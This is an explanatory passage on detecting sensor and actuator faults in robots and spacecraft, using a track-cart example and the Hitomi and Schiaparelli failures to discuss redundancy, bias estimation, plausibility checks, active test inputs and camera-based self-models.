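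When two sensors disagree, their readings alone don't show which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the faulty one by majority vote, provided the sensors fail independently. If all three measure from the same mark on the floor and someone moves the mark, they will agree on the wrong position.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) recommends a running average of NIS for each sensor as a health score. In its example, rain disturbs a camera but not a radar, so the system relies more on the radar. This works well while the filter's prediction is roughly right, but a wrong prediction gives an accurate sensor a bad score. Hitomi's star tracker would have scored badly for this reason. Comparing sensors directly avoids the problem.

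If a sensor's error looks like a constant bias, the textbook suggests adding the bias to the hidden state and letting the filter estimate it. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) also uses this method, which keeps a biased sensor useful. But it needs an independent reference. If the cart has one sensor with an unknown bias b, the observation model is:

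yₜ = xₜ + b + vₜ

Adding 0.30 m to b and subtracting it from every position leaves the readings unchanged, so more driving cannot distinguish an offset in b from an offset in position. Hitomi's filter could estimate the gyroscope bias only while it had star-tracker data.

Extra sensors add weight, cost and false alarms, and they help only if the system uses them. The Hitomi satellite carried two star trackers, but only one was in use because engineers had not finished adjusting them. The planned setting for using both would have made the satellite ignore both whenever either was unavailable, to avoid small changes in orientation during observations.

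After the accident, JAXA recommended that satellites should not keep rejecting a star tracker for long periods. When star-tracker data are unusable, satellites should use measurements such as the Sun sensor's output or the power from the solar panels to decide whether to enter safe mode. Solar power is a convenient check because every such satellite already measures it. However, it can't show orientation while the satellite is in the Earth's shadow, and a loss of power from a damaged panel can be mistaken for a wrong orientation.

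### Physical plausibility checks

Some errors produce physically impossible values, which software can catch without new hardware. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several such checks for future landers. For instance, an altitude cannot be negative or change from 3.7 km to below ground in one second. The software could also have rejected the estimate that Schiaparelli was almost upside down, because in that orientation its radar would have pointed at the sky and received no echo from the ground.

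These checks take little computation, but they miss errors that remain within physical limits. For example, the cart can be at 15.00 m, and a satellite can stay still while it observes a star. Hitomi's estimated orientation and rotation were both physically possible.

The limits can also be wrong. Schiaparelli's rotation sensor measured a real motion that the designers had not expected, because their parachute model left out an oscillation that occurs at supersonic speeds. A plausibility limit based on that model could have flagged a correct measurement as a fault.

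A system must also respond when it detects an impossible value, and a lander cannot pause its descent while engineers investigate. The inquiry concluded that Schiaparelli would have needed backup modes as well as checks. For example, it could have used the radar to work out which way was down.

### Test actions

Some faults are undetectable only because the system never does anything that would reveal them. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a faulty valve. If nobody commands the valve to close, a system with the fault behaves exactly like a healthy one. Kong and colleagues mention lightly tapping a car's brakes to expose a hidden fault.

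The cart can test its emergency brake in a similar way. It applies the brake on a clear stretch of track and commands the motor to move forward 1 m. The cart stays where it is if the brake works, but if the brake is broken, the cart moves and the innovation is about 1 m, with an NIS of about 10. A second test would make the result much more certain.

Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026), in *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, calculate which commands would reveal a small fault best. In a linear system, a fault adds a predictable amount to each innovation, and that amount depends on the past commands. For one sensor, the total evidence is:

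λ = Σ μₜ² / Sₜ

Here μₜ is the average innovation that the fault causes at step t, and Sₜ is the innovation variance. A higher λ makes detection more probable at the same false-alarm rate. If the cart's wheels lose 10% of each movement and each command is to move a metres, μₜ settles at 0.2a, and each step then adds 0.4a² to λ. A 2 m step therefore adds four times as much to λ as a 1 m step.

When several faults are possible, Münster and colleagues choose the commands that give the most evidence for whichever fault is hardest to detect. They can plan all the commands in advance or revise the plan after each reading. In a simulation of a simple mechanical system, their method detected faults more effectively than passive monitoring. Kong and colleagues also chose commands to tell possible faults apart. In simulations of two water tanks and a satellite orbiting Mars, this reduced both failures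 and delays in identifying faults. These simulations don't show how well the tests would work on real machines.

*Active Fault Identification and Robust Control for Unknown Bounded Faults* (2025) warns that test commands may make a system follow its intended path less accurately or break safety limits. Münster and colleagues limit the size of each command, but not where the commands take the system. A cart that tested its wheels with 2 m moves would also need a rule to keep it away from the end of the track.

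Commands alone would never reveal the cart's sensor offset, because whatever the cart does, its readings match those of a healthy cart 0.30 m further along. A test can help only if it brings the cart to a known position. Suppose the cart drives gently against a buffer that stands exactly at 20 m. The average of 20 readings there should be 20.00 m with a standard deviation of 5 cm, so an average of about 20.30 m would clearly reveal the offset. The test depends on the buffer being in the right place, since a displaced buffer will make a healthy sensor appear to have an offset.

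### Watching from outside

A camera beside the loading point would show the cart stopping 30 cm short. Robots can learn what such a camera should show. Hu, Lin and Lipson trained a neural network to predict the shape of a robot arm from its joint angles (*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025).

The arm had four joints and made thousands of varied movements in front of a fixed camera. For any set of joint angles, the network predicts which points in space the arm occupies and which of them the camera can see. It combines these predictions into a silhouette, and training reduces the squared difference between this silhouette and the one in the camera image. The network did not need a design drawing or equations for the arm. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) had already used a learned body model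 to detect and identify damage, but it needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras.

The researchers imitated damage by replacing one link of the arm with a bent one. The joint sensors could not detect the bend, because every joint could still reach its usual angles, but the camera image no longer matched the predicted silhouette. After the network trained on new images of the bent arm, its predictions matched again, so the damage then counted as normal, as it does with other retrained models.

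Hu and colleagues showed convincingly why an outside view helps, but they did not test an alarm. They used one kind of damage and reported no threshold or false-alarm rate. The arm was black and blue against a plain background, which made its outline easy to extract. Each pixel covered about 8 mm at the arm's distance, so a slight bend might not show.

The method can also miss some faults and cannot tell others apart. The camera took each picture only after the joint sensors showed that the arm was within half a degree of its target, so a slightly weak motor could move the arm there late and still produce a normal picture. If someone knocked the camera or a joint sensor developed an offset, the silhouettes would not match even though the arm's shape was unchanged. A mismatch therefore shows that something is wrong with the arm, the joint sensors or the camera, but further checks are needed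 to find out which.

A fixed camera is also of little use once the robot moves out of its view. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2025), in *Egocentric visual self-modeling for autonomous robot dynamics prediction and adaptation*, put the camera on a legged robot. From five recent images and the next motor commands, a network predicts how the robot's body will move. The robot can compare this prediction with the movement it calculates from the changing view. In simulation, the network predicted movement better than versions that used only motor commands or replaced the images with data from inertial sensors, which drift over time.

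Putting the camera on the robot makes the check less independent, because the same images are used for both the prediction and the measurement of what happened. A loose or dirty camera can therefore affect both. A slippery floor can also cause the same mismatch between prediction and measurement as a damaged leg.

In some newer designs, a camera is the robot's only sensor. MIT CSAIL's *Robots that know themselves* describes a soft robotic hand with no built-in sensors that relies on a single camera for control. If someone nudged that camera, the controller and any monitor that used its images would both work from the same shifted view.
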